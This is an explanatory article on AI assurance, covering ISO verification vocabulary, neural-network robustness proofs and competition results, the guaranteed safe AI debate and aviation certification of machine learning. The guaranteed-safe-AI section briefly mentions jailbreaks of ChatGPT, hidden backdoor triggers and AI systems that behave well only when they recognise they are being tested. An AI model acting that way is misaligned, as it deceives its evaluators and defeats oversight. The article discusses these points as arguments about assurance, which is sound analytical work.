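# AI assurance after formal verification: what proof, process, testing and governance evidence can each establish

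## What verification and assurance mean, and how their use in AI widened

AI assurance is the work of giving people good grounds to believe claims about AI systems and the organisations that build them. A developer might claim that its driving software never brings a car too close to a pedestrian, or that its staff review the risks of every model before release. The grounds for believing such claims include mathematical proofs, test scores, company records and an outside auditor's report.

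People tend to call a system "verified" whatever the grounds, but in AI research the word had a much narrower meaning not long ago. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, used "Verified AI" for the goal of designing AI systems that engineers can prove correct against mathematical requirements. Since about 2020, governments, standards bodies and companies have applied "verified", "assured" and "certified" to systems about which nobody has proved anything mathematically. This isn't necessarily a misuse, since the older engineering standards never required proof, but it means two systems can have the same label for quite unrelated reasons.

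### The words and where they come from

Most of the vocabulary comes from standards for ordinary manufactured goods and for the firms that make them. Three families of standards matter most: ISO 9000 on quality management, ISO/IEC 17000 on testing and certification, and ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 on assurance for systems and software. (ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, IEC is its counterpart for electrical technology, and IEEE is a professional association of engineers.) The three families overlap but don't fully agree.

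Suppose a rule for bicycle helmets limits how sharply a dummy head strapped inside may decelerate when a laboratory drops the helmet onto a steel anvil. That rule is a requirement. The final draft of ISO's *Quality management*, the vocabulary behind the ISO 9000 family, defines a requirement broadly as a need or expectation that someone has stated, that custom implies or that is obligatory. ISO published the finished text, *Quality management* (2026), in May 2026 as the fifth edition.

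Verifying a bicycle helmet means confirming, with objective evidence, that it meets its stated requirements. A laboratory drops the helmet, reads the sensor in the dummy head and compares the reading with the limit. Validating the helmet means confirming that it serves its intended use, protecting a cyclist in a fall. Both senses follow the 2015 edition of ISO 9000. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the distinction as two questions: are we building the product right, and are we building the right product? A helmet can pass every drop test and still do badly on the road, for example because real falls twist the head while the test measures only a straight blow. In that case the laboratory tested the helmet correctly, but the requirement was too narrow.

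ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) distinguishes verification from validation differently. It defines verification as confirming that a claim is true, and validation as confirming that a claim is plausible for a specific intended use. Its notes tie verification to claims about events that have already happened and validation to claims about a future use. For example, an assessor would verify the claim that last month's batch passed the drop test, but validate the claim that next year's model will suit small children. Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" to mean scoring a model on held-out data during development. Anyone who reads "validated" on a certificate therefore has to find out which meaning the writer intended.

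Assurance is the most loosely used of these terms. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025) defines it as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Under this definition, assurance always concerns a particular claim. A claim is a true-or-false statement that sets limits on a well-defined property, with limits on the uncertainty, for a stated period and under stated conditions. For example, "Fewer than one helmet in a thousand exceeds the deceleration limit, for five years after manufacture, between freezing point and 40 °C" qualifies as a claim or comes close, whereas "Our helmets are safe" does not.

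Under the ISO/IEC/IEEE software standard, assurance can be grounds for confidence that the specification meets real-world needs, that the finished system meets the specification, or both. According to the same standard, different communities use the term differently. In ISO 9000, for example, "quality assurance" is a part of management, so it refers to something a firm does rather than the grounds for confidence it ends up with.

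Then there is the matter of who does the confirming. Conformity assessment means demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements, and ISO/IEC sorts it by the assessor's relation to the object:

- A first-party assessment comes from the maker. If the maker hires and controls a consultant to do the work, it is still first-party.
- A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest, such as a bike-hire company about to buy ten thousand helmets. Regulators who act for consumers count here too, which may surprise people.
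- A third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

The name for a statement that an object fulfils the requirements depends on who issues it. The maker's own statement is a declaration, and only a third party's statement is a certification. A second party's statement has no special name. Accreditation is a third party's statement that an assessment body is competent and impartial. None of these statements is permanent, and the body that issued a certificate can suspend or withdraw it. A certificate is also not, by itself, a legal guarantee.

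The "object" in these definitions can be a product, but ISO/IEC also lists processes, services, data, claims, persons and organisations. A shopper who sees the word "certified" on the helmet's box can't tell whether an assessor certified the helmet, the way the factory makes helmets, or the firm's management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews by which it controls its work.

### The 2016 programme

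Formal methods are the branch of computer science concerned with proving that systems are correct. An engineer states in a mathematical language what the system must do, and a program searches for a proof that the system does it. Chip designers use these methods routinely, and programmers have used them to find bugs and security holes. Formal verification, in the strict sense, is a mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a precise specification.

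What would it take to do this for AI? Seshia and colleagues, all at the University of California, Berkeley, started from the usual shape of a formal verification problem, which has three inputs. S is a model of the system, E is a model of the environment around it, and Φ (the Greek letter phi) is the property that the system ought to have. In a slide from a later talk Seshia posed the question as "Does S || E satisfy ϕ?", where the double bar stands for the system and the environment running together. Logicians would write the positive answer as

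S ∥ E ⊨ Φ

which holds when every possible run of S inside E satisfies Φ.

The running example in the 2016 paper is a self-driving car that must keep a minimum distance from any object while it moves. S is the car with its sensors and software. E is everything around it, including other drivers and pedestrians. Φ might require that, at every moment t, if speed(t) > 0, then distance(t) ≥ d. The verifier, a program, takes S, E and Φ as inputs and returns yes or no. If the answer is no, it typically also returns a counterexample, a particular run in which the car gets too close. Some tools also supply a proof, or a certificate of correctness, when the answer is yes.

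One bad run is enough to justify a "no", and an engineer can replay it to look for the fault. A "yes" must cover every run the models allow, including runs no tester would have thought to try, which is the main appeal of proof over testing. But a "yes" depends heavily on what the models include. If E has no cyclists, the "yes" doesn't cover situations that involve them.

Seshia and colleagues saw five challenges in carrying the scheme over to AI:

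1. **Environment modelling.** In rush-hour traffic engineers may be unable even to list the variables that matter, and if they play safe with a model that permits more behaviour than is really possible, the verifier is likely to report too many spurious bugs to be of practical use.
2. **Formal specification.** It is hard to state in mathematics what a learned component should do, for instance one that has to tell humans from other objects in a camera image.
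3. **Modelling systems that learn.** S used to be a known program or circuit, whereas a neural network is hard to model even when frozen and may go on changing as new data arrive.
4. **Generating training data.** Changes to an input that are too small for a person to notice can make a learned classifier give the wrong answer, so engineers need systematic ways to generate realistic data for training and testing.
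5. **Scalability.** The proof engines have to cope with larger and more mixed systems than chips, with continuous motion and chance behaviour in them, and some of the resulting questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them in every case.

The researchers avoided the specification problem by specifying the behavior of the whole car instead of the learned component. The minimum-distance property doesn't mention pixels or pedestrians. The other problems were harder to solve. A later revision of the paper grouped data generation with the proof engines and added a new fifth challenge, designing AI systems that are correct by construction. The researchers doubted that anyone could do this for autonomous driving. They thought engineers would have to combine proofs at design time with checks while the car is running and a simpler, formally verified backup module.

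Even the 2016 text used "formal verification" to cover more than proof. It applied the term to any technique that draws on formal methods, explicitly including simulation that searches for violations of a formal specification without guaranteeing to find them all. If such a search finds no violations, that is evidence that the system meets the specification, but not proof. So the meaning of "verification" had begun to widen before anyone from policy or management took up the word.

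### From proofs to claims

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, published in April 2020 by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, addressed a different concern. It examined how outsiders could check what AI developers say about their own conduct. Its central concept is the verifiable claim, meaning one for which people can use evidence and argument to assess how likely it is to be true. The report proposes institutional mechanisms, such as third-party audits and rewards for outsiders who find safety flaws; software mechanisms, such as audit trails that record how a system was developed and what it did; and hardware mechanisms, such as secure chips and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses.

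Under this broader usage, a claim could concern a company's behaviour, which has no S or Φ, and the evidence only had to make the claim more credible. A proof, by contrast, guarantees its conclusion if the models are accepted.

In December 2021 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government advisory body, published a roadmap to what it called an effective AI assurance ecosystem. The Centre wanted a market in which firms would check AI systems for a fee, much as accountants audit company accounts. Formal verification had been the frame for the whole problem five years earlier, but the Centre listed it as one technique among several, along with impact assessment, bias audit, performance testing and certification.

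Standards bodies have since tried to put the methods side by side. Work on one specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, began on 10 November 2022, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of DIN, the German standards institute. A joint working group of the international committees on AI and on software and systems engineering is responsible for it. The specification is the third part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a series on testing AI. It is intended to give guidance on "verification and validation analysis", including formal methods, simulation and evaluation, and is meant for any organisation that develops, deploys or uses AI. Another part of the series covers red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* on testing.

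ISO and IEC had not published the specification by August 2026. The American National Standards Institute's shop then listed it as a final draft, DTS 42119-3.2, and the German standards institute still listed it as a project. The guidance could therefore still change, though the common title exists. Standards for organisations came sooner. ISO/IEC 42001, on how a company manages its AI work, came out in 2023.

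Research on formal proof has continued in parallel with the newer assurance frameworks, often with different people and different readers. In 2019, researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere introduced Scenic, a language for describing scenes such as traffic situations, and VerifAI, a toolkit for the formal design and analysis of AI systems. Other groups found ways to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a neural network's answer. An updated "Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence" appeared in the July 2022 issue of Communications of the ACM, after both the Brundage report and the British roadmap.

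"Verification" has also arguably returned to an earlier meaning rather than widened. In the ISO 9000 sense, it requires objective evidence that something meets specified requirements, and a drop test can provide that evidence. The examples of evidence that ISO/IEC/IEEE gives are the results of tests, inspections, simulations and audits. Proof isn't listed, though nothing rules it out. Someone in certification who calls an AI system "verified" after an audit is using the word as that field has long used it. Misunderstanding arises when the listener has the 2016 sense in mind and takes the word as a promise about every possible run.

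### Four questions for any framework

An assurance framework is a set of rules about what someone claims, what evidence counts and who judges it. ISO/IEC has a near relative of this, the conformity assessment scheme, whose rules describe the objects, identify the requirements and supply the method. Add the identity of the assessor, and there are four things to ask about any framework:

1. What object is the verdict about?
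2. What requirement does the object have to meet?
3. What evidence supports the verdict?
4. Which assessor reached it?

For the self-driving car of 2016, the object is a mathematical model of the car, and the requirement is the minimum distance Φ within the modelled traffic E. The evidence is a proof, and the assessor is a program. That program quite possibly runs on the developer's own computers, which would make this a first-party assessment, however rigorous the mathematics. If the car's maker also holds a certificate for its AI management system, the object of that second assessment is the company, and the requirement is a list of organisational duties. The evidence consists largely of documents and interviews, and the assessor is from outside the company. Both verdicts can be correct, and the maker can advertise the car as "verified" based on either one.

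## What a mathematical proof shows about an AI system

When someone sets out to prove something about a neural network, the property in question is usually local robustness. Take a photograph that the network correctly labels as a car. The network is locally robust at that photograph if no image within a small distance of it gets a different label. Write x₀ for the photograph, ε (epsilon) for the distance and f(x) for the label that the network gives to an image x. The property is then

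f(x) = f(x₀) for every x such that |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i

All the pixels may change at once, but none by more than ε. In the terms of the 2016 programme, S is the network, Φ is the requirement that the label stay the same, and E is reduced from a city street to someone who can change each pixel by at most ε.

Nobody can try every image in that range, and even a sophisticated search can miss the ones the network misreads. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten eight. A standard attack, which repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error, ran for 200 steps from each of ten random starting points. The network still read the result as an eight. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same distance of the original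 that the network read as a two.

### A proof by intervals

Interval bound propagation, the method in that paper's title, is about the simplest way to cover the whole range of inputs at once. The verifier sends a range of values for each pixel through the network, rather than a single image, and calculates a range that each neuron's value must stay within. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

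1. Start with the range from x₀ − ε to x₀ + ε for each input.
2. At a layer of weighted sums, with weights W and constants b, describe the ranges by their midpoints μ and radii r. The new midpoints are Wμ + b and the new radii are |W|r, where |W| is W without its minus signs. Dropping the signs amounts to assuming that every input moves in whichever direction does the most damage.
3. At a ReLU, the common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, apply the operation to both ends of the range. This is enough because ReLU never decreases.
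4. After the last layer, take the lowest possible score of the correct class and subtract the highest possible score of a rival class. If the answer is positive for every rival, the network is robust at x₀.

A network small enough to check by hand has inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 and two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Its output y = h₁ + h₂ − 1 is the margin by which the correct class beats its only rival, so the label stays the same as long as y is positive. With the original inputs, both hidden units equal 1 and so does y. Now let each input move by up to ε:

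| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| x₂ | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| x₁ − x₂, and likewise x₁ + x₂ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| h₁, and likewise h₂ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Computed range of y | 0.6 to 1.4 | −0.2 to 2.2 |
| True minimum of y | 0.8 | 0.4 |

At ε = 0.1, y can't fall below 0.6. That is a proof. It covers infinitely many inputs, and it took a few additions.

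At ε = 0.3, the interval method computes a minimum of −0.2, so it can't rule out an input that flips the label. The true minimum is 0.4, so no such input exists. The computed minimum is too low because the method minimizes the two hidden units separately, even though x₁ − x₂ is lowest only when x₂ is 0.3 and x₁ + x₂ is lowest only when x₂ is −0.3. For this network, the computed minimum is 1 − 4ε and the true one is 1 − 2ε (for ε up to 0.5). The network is therefore robust at every ε below 0.5, but the interval method proves this only below 0.25, so a failed proof isn't evidence that the network is unsafe.

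### Complete and incomplete verifiers

Interval bound propagation is an incomplete method, meaning it can end without an answer. A complete verifier, given enough time, always ends with a proof or a counterexample. Both kinds are supposed to be sound, meaning they report a proof only when the property holds.

One way to make an incomplete verifier complete is to split the problem into pieces, a method called branch and bound. Suppose the verifier splits the range of x₂ at zero. When x₂ is between 0 and 0.3, x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.4 and x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.7, so y is at least 0.1. The other half gives the same bound on y, with the roles of x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ swapped. The two halves therefore prove the property at ε = 0.3, where the single interval calculation failed.

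A verifier can also carry formulas through the network instead of numbers. In the example, both sums are always positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and y = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) − 1 = 2x₁ − 1. The x₂ terms cancel, and the minimum of y is exactly 0.4. Larger networks are rarely this simple, because many ReLUs receive positive values for some inputs and negative values for others. The verifier then has to approximate each of these ReLUs or split it into two cases, and in the worst case every split doubles the total number of cases.

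Gowal and colleagues instead trained the network so that crude bounds would work well on it. Training for provability lowers accuracy, though. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their verified error rate was 67.96% when each pixel value could shift by up to 8/255 (8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255). They therefore had proofs of a correct, stable label for about 32% of the test images.

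### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The best public measure of the field is an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen tools did in July 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines formula-carrying bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

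The benchmarks vary a lot, as a selection of the winner's results shows:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, turn advice to avoid aircraft collisions | 13,000 | Correct advice over ranges of five flight variables | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Sentence classifier for chatbot safety | 4,000 | Same class for a region around a sentence | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
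| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Local robustness at 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Traffic sign recognisers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Local robustness | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 | 138 million | Same label when between one and all 150,528 input values change | 18 | 0 | 18 |

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances in under two minutes each.

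The 138-million-parameter result covers only 18 instances, and most of the other networks had a few million parameters at most. Large language models have hundreds of billions. Certified accuracy has also risen slowly. Among the networks the competition used for its hardest robustness problems, the best at a shift of 8/255 had a certified accuracy of 35.49% on CIFAR-10, only a little above what Gowal and colleagues achieved in 2018. That network labelled 57.19% of the unaltered photographs correctly, while ordinary classifiers get well over 90%.

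A competition entry called SuperSimple shows how much complete methods add. It searches for a counterexample, tries one round of incomplete bounds, and returns "unknown" if neither gives an answer. Without a graphics processor, it settled 1,551 instances, a bit under half the winner's total. Complete methods can still run out of time. In preparatory runs with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 undecided.

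These tools can report "proved" when the property is false. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The fourth-placed tool did so 94 times and the winner once, on a benchmark designed to hide counterexamples from standard searches. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they count a false "proved" as wrong only if another tool finds a real counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, one tool reported proofs for all 200 instances, against 123 for the winner. The benchmark's designers had already filtered out most cases with counterexamples, so the results can't show whether that tool was exceptionally capable or unsound.

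Most of these "proofs" currently depend on the verifier having no serious bugs. The remedy is to make each tool output a proof that a small, separate program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a longer-term goal for the competition.

### From a proof to assessment evidence

A proof about one photograph falls far short of an assessment of a whole product. *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023) gives developers a method for working towards one. The developer models all the system's possible behaviour, states the requirement mathematically, and then applies a formal method. The result is a proof, a counterexample or "inconclusive", so the −0.2 in the worked example would count as inconclusive.

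Much of the work is stating what the result covers. The standard defines a domain as the set of possible inputs, which the developer describes using clearly defined attributes. For face detection, these might include a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels and at least 70% of the face in view. The developer then writes a stability criterion that must name at least the domain, the range of outputs and the expected stability property. The criterion must hold across the domain, which a good result on the training or validation data doesn't establish.

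A guarantee over all valid inputs is much stronger than local robustness at a handful of test images. ISO/IEC acknowledges that a local guarantee doesn't extend to other samples in the dataset. A guarantee over all valid inputs is easier to specify when each input has a clear meaning, such as distance or speed in collision avoidance. It is harder for images because nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values make up a real street.

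Suppose a developer reports proofs that, for 8,000 of 10,000 test photographs, no shift of up to 2/255 in the pixel values changes the model's correct label. These 8,000 proofs are useful evidence, but none of them covers the next photograph the camera takes. The developer can estimate how often the same property could be proved for new photographs, but that estimate is statistical, and its reliability depends on how closely the test photographs resemble the ones in use.

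The standard also allows two networks to be compared only if they perform the same task and the developer applies the criterion on the same domain and with the same objective. Without those rules, a firm could prove stability at a tiny ε and advertise the result next to a competitor's weaker score at a large ε.

For the four questions, the object here is a network, the requirement is the stability criterion, and the evidence is the set of proofs, counterexamples and inconclusive results. The standard is written for AI developers, so the assessment is first-party unless someone outside the developer's organisation repeats it.

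### The specification gap and other limits

Local robustness is popular partly because it is easy to specify, but it is a proxy for what people want, which is for the network to recognise cars. A network that answers "car" to every image is perfectly stable at every photograph of a car. ISO/IEC 24029-2 partly addresses this by defining sensitivity as well as stability, since an output should change when the input changes in an informative way. Someone must still decide which changes are informative.

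More realistic specifications exist, but they can be very narrow. One benchmark in the 2026 competition concerns slight movements of a robot's camera indoors, which are closer to real conditions than independent changes to pixels. It covers movements on the order of 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees, and vibration from a passing lorry could probably move the camera further. The winner proved 93 of the 100 instances.

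The proof for the sentence classifier in the table has a different gap. The classifier's designers wanted chatbots to recognise when a user asks, "Am I talking to a machine?" They generated rewordings of each question, used a language model to turn each rewording into a list of numbers, treated each list as a point, and drew a box around the points. The verifier then checked whether a small network classifies every point in the box correctly. But a new rewording may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that turns it into numbers.

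Modelling the environment raises similar problems. For a drone-control benchmark, the designers trained a small neural network to approximate how a drone moves and used it in place of the equations of motion. The top two tools settled all 80 instances, 68 of them with proofs. These proofs apply to the network's approximation of a drone, so someone has to show separately that real drones move that way.

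Designers have also had to simplify the AI systems themselves so that the tools can handle them. For the vision transformers, they cut the number of layers and replaced one standard component with another. For an object detector, they swapped the main part for a much smaller network. They replaced a database system that chose among several networks with a single larger network, because the tools couldn't handle the choosing. These changes are fine in a competition, but if a company verified a simplified system and then deployed the original, the proof would not cover the deployed system.

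A verifier and the product may use different arithmetic even when the network is the same. Many verifiers use exact real numbers, while computers round every result, and the rounding may vary with the software and the order of operations. Ladner and colleagues had to specify the exact software version in which they checked counterexamples. They accept that such details can affect whether a counterexample very close to a boundary is valid. Some tools account for rounding, but their proofs cover only the computation they model, not a different version running in the product.

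### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

One response to these limits is to model much more of the world. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes an approach of this kind with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

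This is recognisably the old scheme of S, E and Φ, but with a far larger E, because the world model has to cover every future effect that bears on the specification. The model should also err on the side of caution where feasible. The specification might be that the system never takes an action that could plausibly cause harm to a person, which would need formal definitions of "harm" and "cause". The verifier can return a strict yes, a proven upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as the computation continues.

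The case for mathematical proof starts from the limits of testing, because a dangerous system can pass its tests. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a trigger that is cryptographically hard to find in a model. Worse, a system might recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that good tests can support quantitative claims, for example that a car which has driven a million miles without intervention probably fails less than about once per million miles. But that inference fails if other drivers start treating autonomous cars more aggressively, and powerful AI is likely to change its own surroundings in this way.

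They also argue from the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for having a theory but a weaker one for proof in particular, because bridge engineers rely on approximate models, measurements of materials and generous safety margins.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the position paper, identifies two critiques as the most substantive. One is Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds objects that the programme hasn't solved the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone now has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people put that effort directly into threat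 modelling, working out what could go wrong and why.

The other critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024), argues that proofs work on fully specified systems of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules. Even with complete rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the state of the world, which are very hard to get. Engineers have known about limits like these for decades. Dickson concludes that people should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong near-term guarantees against major AI threats.

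Supporters accept many of the particular points but reply that AI systems will increasingly act as adversaries, or work for them, and that ordinary engineering standards don't protect a bridge or a power grid against an opponent who searches for the one weak spot. They argue that only a guarantee covering every available line of attack is enough against such an opponent. They add that engineers' past reluctance to use formal methods is weak evidence about a period in which AI does much of the mathematics. The position paper also allows for several world models, or a probability distribution over them, so nobody has to claim that one model is exactly right.

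The first of these replies explains why a guarantee would be valuable but doesn't show that anyone can get one. Using several world models helps only if at least one contains the mechanism that eventually causes the harm. But Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies to testing too, since a test result also depends on assumptions about the world. Testers often leave those assumptions unwritten, whereas a world model at least gives critics specific ones to challenge.

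Which side is right therefore depends on whether anyone can validate a world model for the setting. Validating one for an aircraft system with five meaningful inputs looks like demanding but ordinary engineering. No one has come close to doing this for a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people, so the critics seem right about the near term.

### Cheaper proofs and the choice of what to prove

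Writing a formal proof used to take a specialist weeks or months, which kept formal methods out of most software. By 2026, AI systems could write long formal proofs. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules, so it rejects the steps that an AI sometimes invents.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the position paper, reported how often AI models could write programs and prove that the programs met given specifications. The models succeeded 27% of the time in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verification. Tegmark expected these rates to improve soon.

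Verifiers have also become easier to build. The runner-up in the 2026 competition, Vibecheck, was built over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It solved 3,108 instances, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. This is strong evidence that Vibecheck works, but it doesn't prove that the program is correct. Separately checkable proofs therefore become more important as verifiers become easier to build.

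Easily produced proofs may also offer a way around the problem of scale. Tegmark argues that instead of deploying a powerful neural network directly, engineers could have it write an ordinary program, then prove that program correct and deploy it in the network's place. This should work well where people can state what the program must do, as with encryption or file storage. It doesn't obviously help with recognising a pedestrian, because nobody has a specification of "pedestrian" to prove the program against.

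Even for simple programs, the specification is easy to get wrong. Suppose an engineer specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in increasing order. A program that throws away its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker will confirm it. The engineer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

*From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026) compares techniques for checking AI-generated code and lists "high modeling cost" as the weakness of formal verification. Modeling is the part of the work that better provers reduce least. An AI can draft the specification and the model of the environment as well as the proof, but a person has to judge whether the draft captures what people need, which a proof checker can't do.

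## What evidence about the development process shows

Most of the software that controls airliners has no mathematical proof of correctness. Aviation authorities approve it largely on evidence about its development, because of the way software fails.

A manufacturer can run a thousand fuel pumps and count how many break, but software doesn't wear out as pumps do. When software fails, the cause is usually a mistake someone made while specifying or writing it, which safety engineers call a systematic fault. Every copy contains the same fault and will fail when the triggering conditions occur. Nobody can count the faults left in a program, because engineers can fix the ones they know about.

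Testing can't show that the most dangerous functions are reliable enough. For failures that could destroy an airliner, engineers aim for fewer than one in a billion flight hours, and one computer would need more than 100,000 years to run for that long. Because assessors can't measure how few faults a program has, aviation came to accept evidence of what people did to avoid and find them.

### How DO-178C links requirements to code

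The main development standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA published in 2011. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have. Level A covers catastrophic effects, level C covers "major" ones such as a significant increase in the crew's workload, and level E covers software that can't affect safety. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives and level D software only 26.

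Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew if it descends below 500 feet with the landing gear up. Developers break this requirement into detailed ones, such as which sensor to read and how often. Programmers then write the code and link each piece of it to the requirement it serves. A reviewer can follow these links forwards to find requirements that nobody implemented, and backwards to find code that serves no requirement.

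Testers write their tests from the requirements, and a tool then reports which parts of the code the tests ran. If a branch never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the branch shouldn't be there. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, so if a decision depends on the altitude and the landing gear, testers have to vary them separately.

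Evidence about the development process does not establish a failure rate. Under DO-178C, level A describes the rigour of the work, and the standard explicitly states that a software level does not imply any particular failure rate.

Machine learning breaks the links between requirements and code. A neural network that finds the runway in pictures from a camera in an aircraft's nose may have to work in rain, but no line of its code is about rain. The program mostly multiplies and adds, and it runs the same instructions on a wet day as on a dry one. A good detector differs from a bad one in the values of its weights, which may number in the millions and which nobody wrote. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two bodies that write many of aviation's technical standards, contrasts ordinary software, which people design for other people to read, with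 a neural network, whose low-level design is produced by a machine and doesn't trace directly to the network's purpose.

The coverage check also fails, because a single sunny photograph can exercise almost all the code that runs the network. The tool would therefore show nearly complete coverage after one test.

### EASA's learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed an approach called learning assurance, which moves much of the evidence from the code to the data and the training. The second issue of EASA's AI concept paper, from March 2024, defines learning assurance as planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained model should then meet its requirements, work on data it hasn't seen and keep working despite disturbances.

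Engineers usually draw software development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests of increasingly large parts. EASA draws it as a W because the developer goes down and up twice, once to train a model and once to build it into the aircraft.

The company seeking approval first writes requirements that state what the model must do and define its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it should work. For a camera system, these conditions include distance, angle, time of day, weather, and image properties such as brightness, contrast and blur. Specialists then review whether the requirements are correct and complete.

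In data management, the developer collects and labels examples and divides them into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set. For safety-related uses, the test set should share no data with the other two. The developer also has to show that the data are accurate, traceable to their source, complete and representative.

Completeness is the hardest property to demonstrate. EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes and counting the examples in each, but ten parameters with ten ranges each produce ten billion boxes. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes this as a significant engineering hurdle, since EASA wants evidence that the domain has no safety gaps. EASA accepts that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work, case by case.

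Before training, the developer writes down the type of model, the learning algorithm, the performance measures and the acceptable results. Afterwards, the developer keeps the training curves and shows that the training can be reproduced. EASA doesn't yet accept applications in which the model keeps learning in service.

EASA also wants a generalisation bound, which is a limit on how much worse the model may do in operation than in development. One formula in its guidance is

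G < √[(d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N]

where G is the gap between the two error rates, N is the number of training examples and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The VC dimension, d, is roughly the largest number of examples that this type of model could learn to label in any way whatsoever. With d at one million, which is not large for a neural network, the developer would need about 3.5 billion examples to bring the gap down to five percentage points. By comparison, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, assembled about 110,000 runway images. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data. It allows bounds calculated from a large test set instead.

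In learning process verification, the developer uses the test set to check the trained model against its requirements. The developer tests the model's stability throughout the domain and its robustness in conditions such as snow and fog. If the model does badly and the developer then improves it, the test set may no longer count as independent, and a new one may be needed.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone can't satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite test set certifies correct behaviour on every possible input. EASA regards formal methods as promising here but notes that they seem limited to local evaluations, such as proofs of local robustness.

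Model implementation is the second V. Engineers convert the trained model into a form that the aircraft's computer can run, which may mean different arithmetic and hardware. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) concerns the central check at this stage, whether the implemented model still behaves as the trained one did. The developer can run the same test set on both and check that the outputs agree within a stated tolerance. A proof about the trained network may not hold for the implemented one, and this comparison addresses that gap fairly directly. The code that runs the model still goes through ordinary software assurance under DO-178C.

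At the end, the developer confirms that all the verification work is complete. For performance, this includes results for every pair of domain parameters. Ten parameters with ten ranges each give 4,500 pairwise combinations, which is manageable, but covering them all does not guarantee an image that combines rain, a low sun and worn runway markings.

### The state of the rules in 2026

EASA's 2024 guidance was never a definitive means of complying with the law. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), the agency planned another proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

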